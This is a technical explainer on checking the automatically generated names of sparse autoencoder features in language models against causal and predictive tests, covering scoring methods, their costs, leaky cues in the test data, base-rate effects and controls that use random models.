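# Validating named features of sparse autoencoders against causal tests

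## Sparse autoencoder features and what their names claim

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary, and each entry is a feature. Dictionaries contain thousands or millions of features, too many for people to inspect, so another language model usually reads some of the text that activates a feature and gives the feature a short name, such as "legal terms and court case references". Researchers rely on these names to report what a model represents, to find features connected with deception or bias, and to choose which feature to edit when they try to change the model's behaviour.

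A feature's name is a hypothesis, often a vague one. "Legal terms" could mean that the feature activates on legal text, that it makes the model write legal text, or that the model relies on it to reason about law. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

### From activations to features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called the activation vector, written h. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) partly uses Pythia-70M, a small open model whose vectors have 512 numbers. Researchers can read h at different places in a layer, including the residual stream and the MLP. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its results. The MLP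 is the part of a layer made up of individual neurons, each of which produces one number.

The simplest way to interpret h is to look at what each neuron responds to, but this often failed because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons gives each concept its own combination of neurons, and so its own direction in activation space. The combinations overlap, but they interfere little as long as only a few concepts are present at once. On this account, a neuron responds to unrelated things because it belongs to many combinations, so it makes more sense to name directions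 than neurons.

This account is now in dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its classic examples of mixed neurons. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) studied 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. Going back to neurons would not solve the problem with names. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds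 the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when that neuron fires does not mention John.

A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions in two steps. An encoder turns h into a much longer vector, z = f(h), in which nearly every entry is zero. The entry for a given feature is that feature's activation on the token, and the feature fires when the entry is above zero. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original vector:

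ĥ = b + Dz

Here b is a fixed offset and D is a matrix with one column per feature. The column is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires, in proportion to its activation. In the simplest design, the one Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder is a single matrix multiplication with a bias, followed by a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Several designs from 2024 change that last step, for instance by learning a threshold that an activation must pass to count at all. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual training objective as

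L = E[ ‖h − b − D f(h)‖² + λ Ω(z) ]

where E is the average over many tokens. The squared term measures how far the reconstruction misses h. The penalty Ω(z) grows with the amount of activity in z (often it is simply the sum of the absolute values), and λ sets how much accuracy the training will give up for a shorter list of active features. Some later designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active features directly.

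In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries don't capture the remaining variance, which complicates any attempt to edit one feature cleanly.

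The autoencoder is trained to compress activations, and its objective does not include what the model does next, so training gives no signal about which parts of the activations the later layers use. Bricken and colleagues noted that a feature could therefore, in principle, capture a regularity in the training text that has no bearing on how the network functions. A feature's effect on the output is fresh evidence because training never used it.

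### How a feature gets its name

Automatic naming began with neurons. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). They released the explanations and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues applied the method to autoencoder features later that year, and Templeton and colleagues applied it to features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

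The procedure has changed little since. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe it in detail in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first run the model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they select 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active and give them to the explainer, the language model that proposes the name (theirs was Llama 3.1 70B). The activating tokens are marked, and the strength of each activation is listed after the passage. The explainer describes what the passages have in common in a phrase or a sentence. One feature fired in passages about a value that "will contractively return", people who "want to quickly circle back" and others who "were forced to retreat". The explainer's name for it began "Prepositions and verbs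 denoting directional movement or change". At 2025 prices, a million names cost about $200. A language model acting as judge can then test each name on passages the explainer has not seen.

A feature's name depends on which passages the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest activations tends to write a concise, specific name that fits those passages but misses the rest of the feature's range. Random sampling from all activations gives names with wider coverage, though they sometimes describe the strongest cases less well, and sampling evenly from every tenth of the range can produce a name too broad to be informative. A 32-token window also hides any pattern that extends over a longer text. Rare features are hard to name because the explainer has little or no text to work from. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's open model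 Gemma 2 9B, about 30 percent of the features in an average layer fired no more than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15 percent never fired.

Even with ideal sampling, the explainer in this procedure is given only the text up to and around the point where the feature fires, but not the feature's effects. In an example from OpenAI, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences, and "full stops" would be a correct name in either case.

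### Looking at the output side

A cheap way to guess at a feature's effect is to read its decoder direction through the model's vocabulary. At the end of its computation a language model multiplies its last activation vector by a matrix, the unembedding, which produces one score (a logit) for every token it could write next. The logit lens applies that final step early, to a vector from the middle of the model. For a feature with decoder direction d, the calculation is

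ℓ = Wᵀ LN(d)

where W is the unembedding matrix and LN is the rescaling that the model performs before it. Sorting ℓ gives the tokens that the direction would favour most if it reached the output unchanged. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, keep the top twenty as a summary of the feature.

The condition "if it reached the output unchanged" matters because later layers may transform the direction or not use it. The reading is most trustworthy in a one-layer model such as the one Bricken and colleagues studied, where little computation remains after the features. Even there, they noted that it could overstate a feature's role, because the feature's effect on the output might be too small to matter, or the feature might fire only where other features have already made the favoured tokens very unlikely.

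Changing the feature while the model runs gives firmer evidence. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero or a reference value, to compare the model's output with and without the change. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, to see what the model then writes.

### The claims inside a name

When an explainer names a feature X, the most modest reading is that the feature fires on X. *Naming agreement* is how well the name predicts where the feature fires on unseen text. Agreement is lower when the feature fires where X is absent or fails to fire where X is present, and it can vary with activation strength. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist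 attractions, so the name is too narrow for the weaker activations.

On a stronger reading, a feature's name also implies that the feature affects what the model writes. *Causal influence* is how much the model's output changes when someone edits the feature. An accurately named feature can have almost no causal influence if later layers never use the pattern it tracks. Large causal influence isn't evidence that the name is right, because it measures only the size of the change in output and not its direction.

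Most people who steer with a feature make a more specific assumption, that strengthening a feature named X gives more X. *Effect agreement* is how well the name describes the change that editing the feature produces. It can fail even when the feature is orderly and easy to understand. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in Pythia that fires almost only on apostrophes. Ablating it reduced the model's prediction of "s" more than that of any other token. An "s" follows the apostrophe in possessives and in words like "let's". The name "apostrophes" therefore describes where the feature fires but not its effect, which is to make the model predict an "s" next. A reader who knows some English can see how the two are related, but the relation may be much less obvious for a more abstract feature.

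The strongest reading of a feature's name is that the unedited model uses the feature to compute X. Jing Huang and colleagues distinguished this kind of claim from claims about firing in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). An explanation may claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a concept, or that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept, meaning that the concept's influence on the output passes through it. A successful edit does not establish that the unedited model uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an edit can change the answer by a route the model does not take when left alone, and that ablating a feature the model does use can have little effect because another path does the same work. They ask for tests of these alternative routes before anyone concludes that a feature plays a role in the model's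 own computation, and no single score of the kinds defined above can replace those tests.

Sometimes a feature's name fits both the text that activates it and its effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues interpreted one feature as "Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of their training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. Its decoder direction favoured Arabic characters, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held the feature at its highest observed value after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, the model continued in Arabic script. However, they had picked this feature because it was easy to check, and a writing system is an unusually well-defined category.

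### "Primary" and "hair"

Two features from Gemma 2 show how much the readings can differ. Arad and colleagues used logit-lens tokens instead of written names to label them. These tokens are spellings of "primary" for a feature in layer 8 and forms of "hair" for a feature in layer 22. Each feature has an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in its logit-lens list. The output score reflects how likely the model is to produce the listed tokens when it is steered strongly along the feature.

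The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. It fires on the word "primary", so an explainer shown its passages could easily describe it. When the model was given the opening "She saw a", weak steering had no effect. Medium steering produced a teacher, which Arad and colleagues counted as no steering effect, and strong steering produced the word "school" repeatedly, with "primary" appearing only occasionally. The model was continuing as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. The feature therefore has an intelligible effect, but steering with it is a poor way to get text about primary things.

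For "hair" the scores are reversed, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a well-chosen steering strength, the model wrote "She saw a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", and it collapsed into repeating the word only when Arad and colleagues steered much harder. An input score of 0 means that the tokens on which the feature fires hardest are not the tokens it promotes, so the feature can still fire. It may fire where "hair" is likely to come next. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that behaves this way. It makes the model write words to do with reputation and is active where such words are likely to come next, but the texts that activate it have no simple description of their own. An explainer given only activating passages could easily give the "hair" feature a name that does not mention hair, and a researcher searching the names for a feature to steer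 with would then miss it.

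## Testing whether a name predicts when the feature fires

Testing whether a name predicts when a feature fires takes less work than testing any effect on the output, because it requires only text and a record of where the feature fires. The usual method treats the name as a classifier. A judge sees the name but not the activations and predicts which passages make the feature fire, and the researcher compares these predictions with the record.

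A useful test of a feature's name has to catch both names that are too broad and names that are too narrow. A July 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI illustrates both errors with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The name "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers nearly every place where the feature fires, but low precision because it also covers many places where the feature doesn't fire. The name "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but misses every "won't stop".

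### Setting up the test

The researcher first splits the text into one part for naming and another for scoring. Without the split, a name that describes a coincidence in the naming passages would get a perfect score. Each document should go entirely into one part, because passages from the same article often share a topic and vocabulary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this rule, with about 500,000 tokens of articles in each part.

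Next, the explainer writes a name from the naming articles. In that paper, it sees up to ten of the feature's strongest activations and five more from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. The scoring set also needs passages from the whole range, up to 50 in this case, because a name can fit the strong activations and fail on the weak ones. It must also include passages in which the feature doesn't fire. Otherwise, a judge could answer "yes" every time, and the vaguest name could score highest. The paper adds 50 random passages of this kind, and up to 50 more that are harder to reject because another feature with a similar decoder direction fires in them.

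The judge receives the name and the passages without any activation values. In this paper, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct each write names and judge the other's, so neither judges its own.

### What the judge predicts

OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons introduced *simulation*. The judge reads the name and a passage and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predicted ones s:

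r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Simulation is the most demanding of these tests, since the judge has to find the right token and estimate how strongly the feature fires there. It also takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a few passages, some with the strongest activations and some random. EleutherAI pointed out that this favours recall. A judge that predicts firing on every "stop" can reach a high correlation even if the feature fires on only some of them.

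In *detection*, the judge only decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the score as plain accuracy:

DS = (1/|C|) Σ 1{ŷ(c) = y(c)}

Here C is the set of test passages, y(c) is 1 if the feature fires at any token of passage c and 0 otherwise, ŷ(c) is the judge's answer, and 1{…} counts the matches. Detection does not test whether the name picks out the right token, because a name that describes the passage's topic may be enough to score well. It also cannot distinguish features that share a name, such as the 101 features named "plural nouns" in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). The paper proposes adding discrimination scoring, which pairs passages for the feature with passages for other features that tend to fire on the same texts, and counts how often the judge finds that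 the name fits the feature's own passage better.

*Fuzzing* applies the same yes-or-no question to single tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are correct. EleutherAI took seven firing passages from each tenth of the activation range and marked the active tokens in five and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. A name that describes the tokens but not their context can score well. Paulo and colleagues found a feature, named for verbs that link a subject to additional information, that scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised a marked "is" as such a verb but could not tell which of many ordinary sentences would make the feature fire. Fuzzing can also be too easy. A feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could recognise a marked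 address without knowing which part activates the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) adds that detection and fuzzing items can contain cues that allow correct answers without the name.

*Surprisal* scoring uses a language model's own predictions in place of an explicit answer. For each passage x, it measures how much the name helps the model to predict the text:

I(x) = log p(x | name) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

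A good name should help more on passages where the feature fires than on passages where it doesn't. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random passage from the first group has a higher I than a random passage from the second, so 0.5 is chance. *Embedding* scoring also uses the AUROC, but ranks passages by the similarity between vectors for the name and the passage. Embedding scoring works well when the name describes a subject and badly when it describes a grammatical function. One feature that fires on words such as "plus" scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding, since sentences containing "plus" can be about anything.

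To save work, some researchers have the judge predict a feature's activation strength without giving a value for every token. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the judge assigns each of 50 documents to a band of activation strength, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bands.

### Writing new text from the name

A judge can also work in the opposite direction and write text that fits the name, which the researcher then feeds to the model to see whether the feature fires. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, call their version clarity:

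clarity = | 2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1 |

Here a_c is the activation on a passage written from the name, a_n is the activation on a passage from ordinary text, and P is the share of all such pairs in which a_c is larger. A clarity of 0 means the activations do not separate the two kinds of passage, and 1 means they separate them completely. One example is a feature that was named "belt" but responds to the expression "under someone's belt". The name did well on natural text because the strongly activating passages contain the word. Its clarity was low because text written about belts seldom contains the idiom.

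Generated text is weaker evidence about recall. A model asked for examples of the "stop" feature might write only sentences with "don't", so the researcher would not learn how the feature responds to "won't". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, conclude that such tests favour names that are too specific, because the generated texts are only a sample of what the name covers. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions of neurons to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, but this result does not establish what else makes them fire.

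The comparison texts also matter. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026), which uses named features to predict the outcomes of clinical trials, first counted how often generated passages pushed a feature above half of its maximum activation. Neurons and random directions are active on almost any text, so they passed this threshold on 36 to 66 percent of passages written from another feature's name. For autoencoder features, the figure was 2 to 4 percent. Shen therefore compared passages written from a feature's own name with passages written from other names.

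### Cost and agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues compared five of these scores with human ratings. People read a name beside a passage and chose one of four grades, from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activation. The ratings covered 81 names and 700 passages. The costs below are for 100 test passages per feature. Llama 3.1 70B is the judge for every score except embedding, which uses a small separate model.

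| Score | Prediction | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | whether the passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | the passage itself, with and without the name | not given | 0.34 |
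| Embedding | similarity of name and passage | $50 | 0.32 |

The cheaper way to run simulation requires the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which providers of leading closed models did not offer. Without them, the judge has to work one token at a time.

With only 81 names, the order of the top three is uncertain. The 95 percent interval around fuzzing's 0.69 runs from about 0.55 to 0.79 by the standard approximation, which includes the values for simulation and detection. Surprisal and embedding score clearly lower than fuzzing. The raters judged how well a name fits a given passage, which is more relevant to recall than to precision.

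The scores measure partly different things. Across 800 names, the correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.79 between embedding and surprisal, but only 0.15 between simulation and surprisal. Fuzzing and simulation depend on finding the right token, while embedding and surprisal depend more on the subject of the passage. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. Fuzzing and detection together cover both the token and the subject, and they take little compute.

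A score that agrees with people's judgments may still not be repeatable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested repeatability by scoring features of two open models several times while changing one part of the procedure. They report the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. When they only reworded the names, this share was 0.82 and 0.93 on the two models for detection, and 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. When they drew new passages from the same corpus, it was no higher than 0.35 for any scoring method on either model. The ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as chance would predict.

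Averages over many features were much steadier than scores for individual features. Larger test sets should reduce the noise in individual scores, but anyone who picks a feature for its high score should repeat the test on fresh passages before relying on it. Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection was the most stable overall of the scores they compared, and they advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

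### Names from the strongest activations

Names written only from a feature's strongest activations tend to be too narrow, because those activations resemble each other more than they resemble the weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature whose strongest activations concern buffers that separate or protect things. It activates more weakly on words such as "buff" and "Buffy". The name written from the strongest activations mentioned only buffers and scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A name written from the whole range of activations included the other words and scored 0.95 and 0.93.

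Across the test features, names written from the strongest activations had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, against 0.77 for names written from all tenths of the activation range. Names assigned at random scored 0.51. The first two sets of names differed more in the kind of error than in their medians. Names written from the strongest activations produced fewer false positives on passages where the feature was silent, but more missed passages where it fired, and their accuracy fell fastest on weak activations. A test that also uses only the strongest activations cannot detect this drop, so it makes sense to compute recall separately for each part of the range.

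Sampling examples from a wider range of activations does not always produce a better name. For a food-related feature, the explainer used the strongest activations to produce a name about meals and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When given a random sample from the whole range, it produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, little better than chance.

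### Precision, recall and rare features

Any test with yes-or-no answers produces four counts. True positives (TP) are firing passages that the judge accepts, and false negatives (FN) are firing passages that it rejects. False positives (FP) are silent passages that it accepts, and true negatives (TN) are silent passages that it rejects. The common measures follow from these:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

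recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[ (TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN) ]

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is the score expected from guessing, and unlike F1 it counts correct rejections.

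Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of the passages where the feature fires and wrongly accepts 5 percent of those where it is silent. A balanced test with 1,000 passages of each kind then gives 900 true positives, 100 false negatives, 50 false positives and 950 true negatives. Precision is 900/950, or 0.95, F1 is 0.92 and MCC is 0.85, and most researchers would call a name with these scores excellent.

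In ordinary text the feature might fire in one passage per thousand. Among a million passages, 1,000 make it fire and the judge accepts 900 of them. It also accepts 5 percent of the 999,000 silent passages, which is 49,950. Precision falls to 900/50,850, or about 0.018. F1 falls to 0.03 and MCC to 0.12, although neither the name nor the judge has changed. In general, for recall r, false-positive rate q and a share π of passages in which the feature fires,

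precision = rπ / [ rπ + q(1 − π) ]

Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of their data, so a rate of one in a thousand is not extreme. To reach a precision of 0.5 at that rate, the judge in the example could wrongly accept only about one in 1,100 silent passages. A test with 100 silent passages is too small to establish this, because even if the judge made no errors, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3 percent. High scores on a balanced test therefore show that a name separates firing passages from typical silent ones, but not that most text matching the name activates the feature.

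Several popular scores cannot reveal the problem. The AUROC does not depend on how often the feature fires. In the example, accuracy rises from 92.5 percent on the balanced test to 95 percent in ordinary text, where a judge that always answered "no" would reach 99.9 percent. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports an "InterpScore" based on the harmonic mean of recall and the share of silent passages correctly rejected. For this judge, that mean is 0.92 at any firing rate. "Interpretability scores" from different papers may therefore measure very different things.

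Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for this weakness. They took units with a known correct concept and corrupted the concept's labels, either by deleting half of the positive ones, which imitates a name that is too narrow, or by adding as many false ones, which imitates a name that is too broad. A sound measure should fall in both cases. Only F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which is TP / (TP + FP + FN), passed. Accuracy and AUROC failed, chiefly because they hardly changed when the concept was too broad and the unit rarely fired. Correlation also failed when the test sample was unrepresentative, with half of it made up of the inputs that activated the unit most strongly.

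### A naming exercise with 11,082 features

Shen's *SAE-Audit* applied a detection test to a large part of a 65,536-feature dictionary from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The text was 20,000 passages from the eligibility criteria of 1,791 clinical trials, split by trial into two halves. Features qualified for naming if they were active on at least 30 passages and at most a quarter of the passages in each half.

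For each feature, the explainer saw six active and six inactive passages from the first half and proposed two names. The judge received both names with six active and six inactive passages from the second half, in random order, and listed the passages that fitted each name. The explainer and the judge were the same model, deepseek-v4-flash. Shen kept the name with the higher Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and accepted it if its MCC was at least 0.7. This threshold allows one mistake among the twelve passages, or two of the same kind (two active passages missed or two inactive passages listed).

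Of the 11,082 features that received names, 1,772 passed. The median F1 was 0.600, and 3,196 names reached an F1 of 0.70. The judge classified all twelve passages correctly for only 181 names. Most of these features therefore have names that only loosely predict when they fire on clinical text, even though each name was chosen from two candidates.

Shen compared the two candidates on the same twelve passages that supplied the final score, which favours the names somewhat. Luck cannot explain most of the passes, however, because a judge that tossed a coin for every passage would pass only about 1 percent of single names and 2 percent of pairs, or about 230 of the 11,082. A bigger limitation is that each test included only six inactive passages, and a name could pass with false positives on two of them. The median feature was active on 1.2 percent of passages. If its name wrongly matched a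 third of all inactive passages, only about 4 percent of the passages matching the name would activate the feature, even with perfect recall.

Shen later ran a stricter test on 162 features that a model for predicting trial completion had selected from the accepted vocabulary. The test gave these features new names and used separate sets of trial protocols to write, choose between and score them. All 162 features had passed the earlier test, but 46 percent reached an MCC of 0.7 on ten strongly activating and ten inactive passages. The share fell to 25 percent when the ten active passages ranged evenly from weak to strong activation.

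## Checking that a naming score is not inflated

A judge can score well on unseen passages even when the name is poor. The way the test is built may reveal the answers, or the name may be so broad that it fits hundreds of other features equally well. The name may also be accurate but describe something trivial, such as a single word, that an autoencoder would find even in a model that had learned nothing. Researchers have built a control for each of these.

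### Answers hidden in the test data

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen measured how well simple rules do on published naming tests without using the name or the text. Much of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their names and stored test results. Chen used its fuzzing runs for 500 random features from GPT-2 small. In these runs, a judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the name.

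Neuronpedia cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak usually falls on the ninth token, which is then marked. In passages where the feature does not fire, the software places marks using a fixed random seed, and they almost never land on the ninth token. A rule that ignores the feature's name and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (the average of its accuracy on passages where the feature fires and passages where it does not). The language models that judged the same items using the name reached 0.838.

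The number of marks distinguishes activating passages from silent ones just as well. Activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and silent ones 3.6, and a rule based only on the count scored 0.969. The stored runs do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. This required inferring the seed, which does not affect the counting rule. If the marks in silent passages had fallen at random, the ninth-token rule would have scored 0.880.

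Other test sets have different cues. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use longer passages in which the peak can be anywhere. This lowers the centre rule's score to 0.552, but the counting rule scores 0.981. EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in silent passages, so a rule that rejects any passage with a mark there scores 0.978. The software also reuses a random seed, so the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature.

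Simulation scores can also be inflated, because the test sets mix the strongest passages with random ones. A judge can score well by telling active passages from inactive ones, without finding the right tokens within them. OpenAI's 2023 data lists each neuron's five most activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else has an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, which used the neurons' names. GPT-4 did not have the order of the passages, so it could not have used this rule, but the comparison shows that a score of this size requires no knowledge of which tokens activate a neuron.

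Chen separates the two skills by splitting the correlation into a part within passages and a part between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A judge that predicted each passage's true average for every token in it would score η, which is 0.288 on OpenAI's data. Reporting r_w next to r shows how much of a score comes from finding the right tokens.

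To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random offsets, so that the peak could fall anywhere. Nearly all of the 49 GPT-2 features had five activating windows and five random ones. Predicting activity at the centre now scored 0.003, and predicting it at the best single position scored 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right names and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the names between features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with the right names and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The names therefore carry information about where these features fire.

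Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages for the same features, but those passages are also shorter and include fewer random ones, so the position cue may not explain the whole difference. The cue may not change how the features rank. Jev's scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.732, and a test that Chen had specified in advance found no evidence that the cue reordered the features. Scores from such data are a poor guide to how good a name is in absolute terms, but they may still be useful for comparing features.

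Removing the marking cues requires a change to the silent passages. For any rule g that uses only the marks, balanced accuracy has an upper limit:

BA(g) ≤ ½ [1 + TV(P₊, P₋)]

P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of marks in firing and silent passages. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Drawing the marks for silent passages from P₊ makes this distance zero, so any rule that uses only the marks performs at chance. Chen derived this fix but did not build the test.

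Fixed rules are also a fairly weak baseline, because the text alone gives clues about which tokens activate a feature. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict these tokens. It scored 0.526 on new features when trained with feature names and 0.438 when trained without them.

### Random models and random dictionaries

Even a fair test may give a high score to a feature that is unrelated to what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so no token had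 a stable representation.

Llama 3.1 70B named and judged 100 features from each autoencoder. On the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose naming scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

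One possible explanation is that random layers preserve structure already present in the text. If an input is a sparse sum of word directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sparse sum with the same coefficients but different directions. An autoencoder can still find a direction for the word "small". A judge can correctly confirm that this feature fires on "small", but the score is not evidence that the model learned the concept.

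Heap and colleagues found a difference that the naming scores miss. They measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = − Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t in its strongest passages. In the trained model, H rose with depth. In the random models it stayed low, because most features fired on one word or a few. Only the trained model had features that fired on varied tokens and still had accurate names. For this reason, Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, only that average naming scores cannot establish that they do.

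*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also reports high detection scores on a GPT-2 with random weights. The features from that model did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from another seed, so the paper proposes reappearance as an additional check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for testing every interpretability method on randomised networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper calls passing a test on randomised networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well.

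Another baseline keeps the trained model and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values
- a frozen encoder, whose random weights determine what each feature responds to, so that training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder
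- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values

GPT-4o-mini named 200 features from each version and judged each name on 50 activating and 50 random passages. For one common design, the average accuracy was 0.90 with full training and about 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. The soft-frozen version also came close on sparse probing, which measures how well single features identify a concept such as a profession (0.66 against 0.72). It matched full training on RAVEL, which involves editing one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and checking that other facts stay the same (0.73 against 0.72).

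These results are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they may seem. Naming scores depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version trains its encoder freely. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn to some extent. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to it, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

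Across layers, models and designs, full training was also significantly better than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The naming scores come from a single run and were not tested for significance.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the randomness of single directions matters even if features are meaningful in groups, because researchers name and steer with features one at a time. When they allowed the probe five features instead of one, the best restricted version still scored only 3 to 8 percent lower than full training. They describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against autoencoders.

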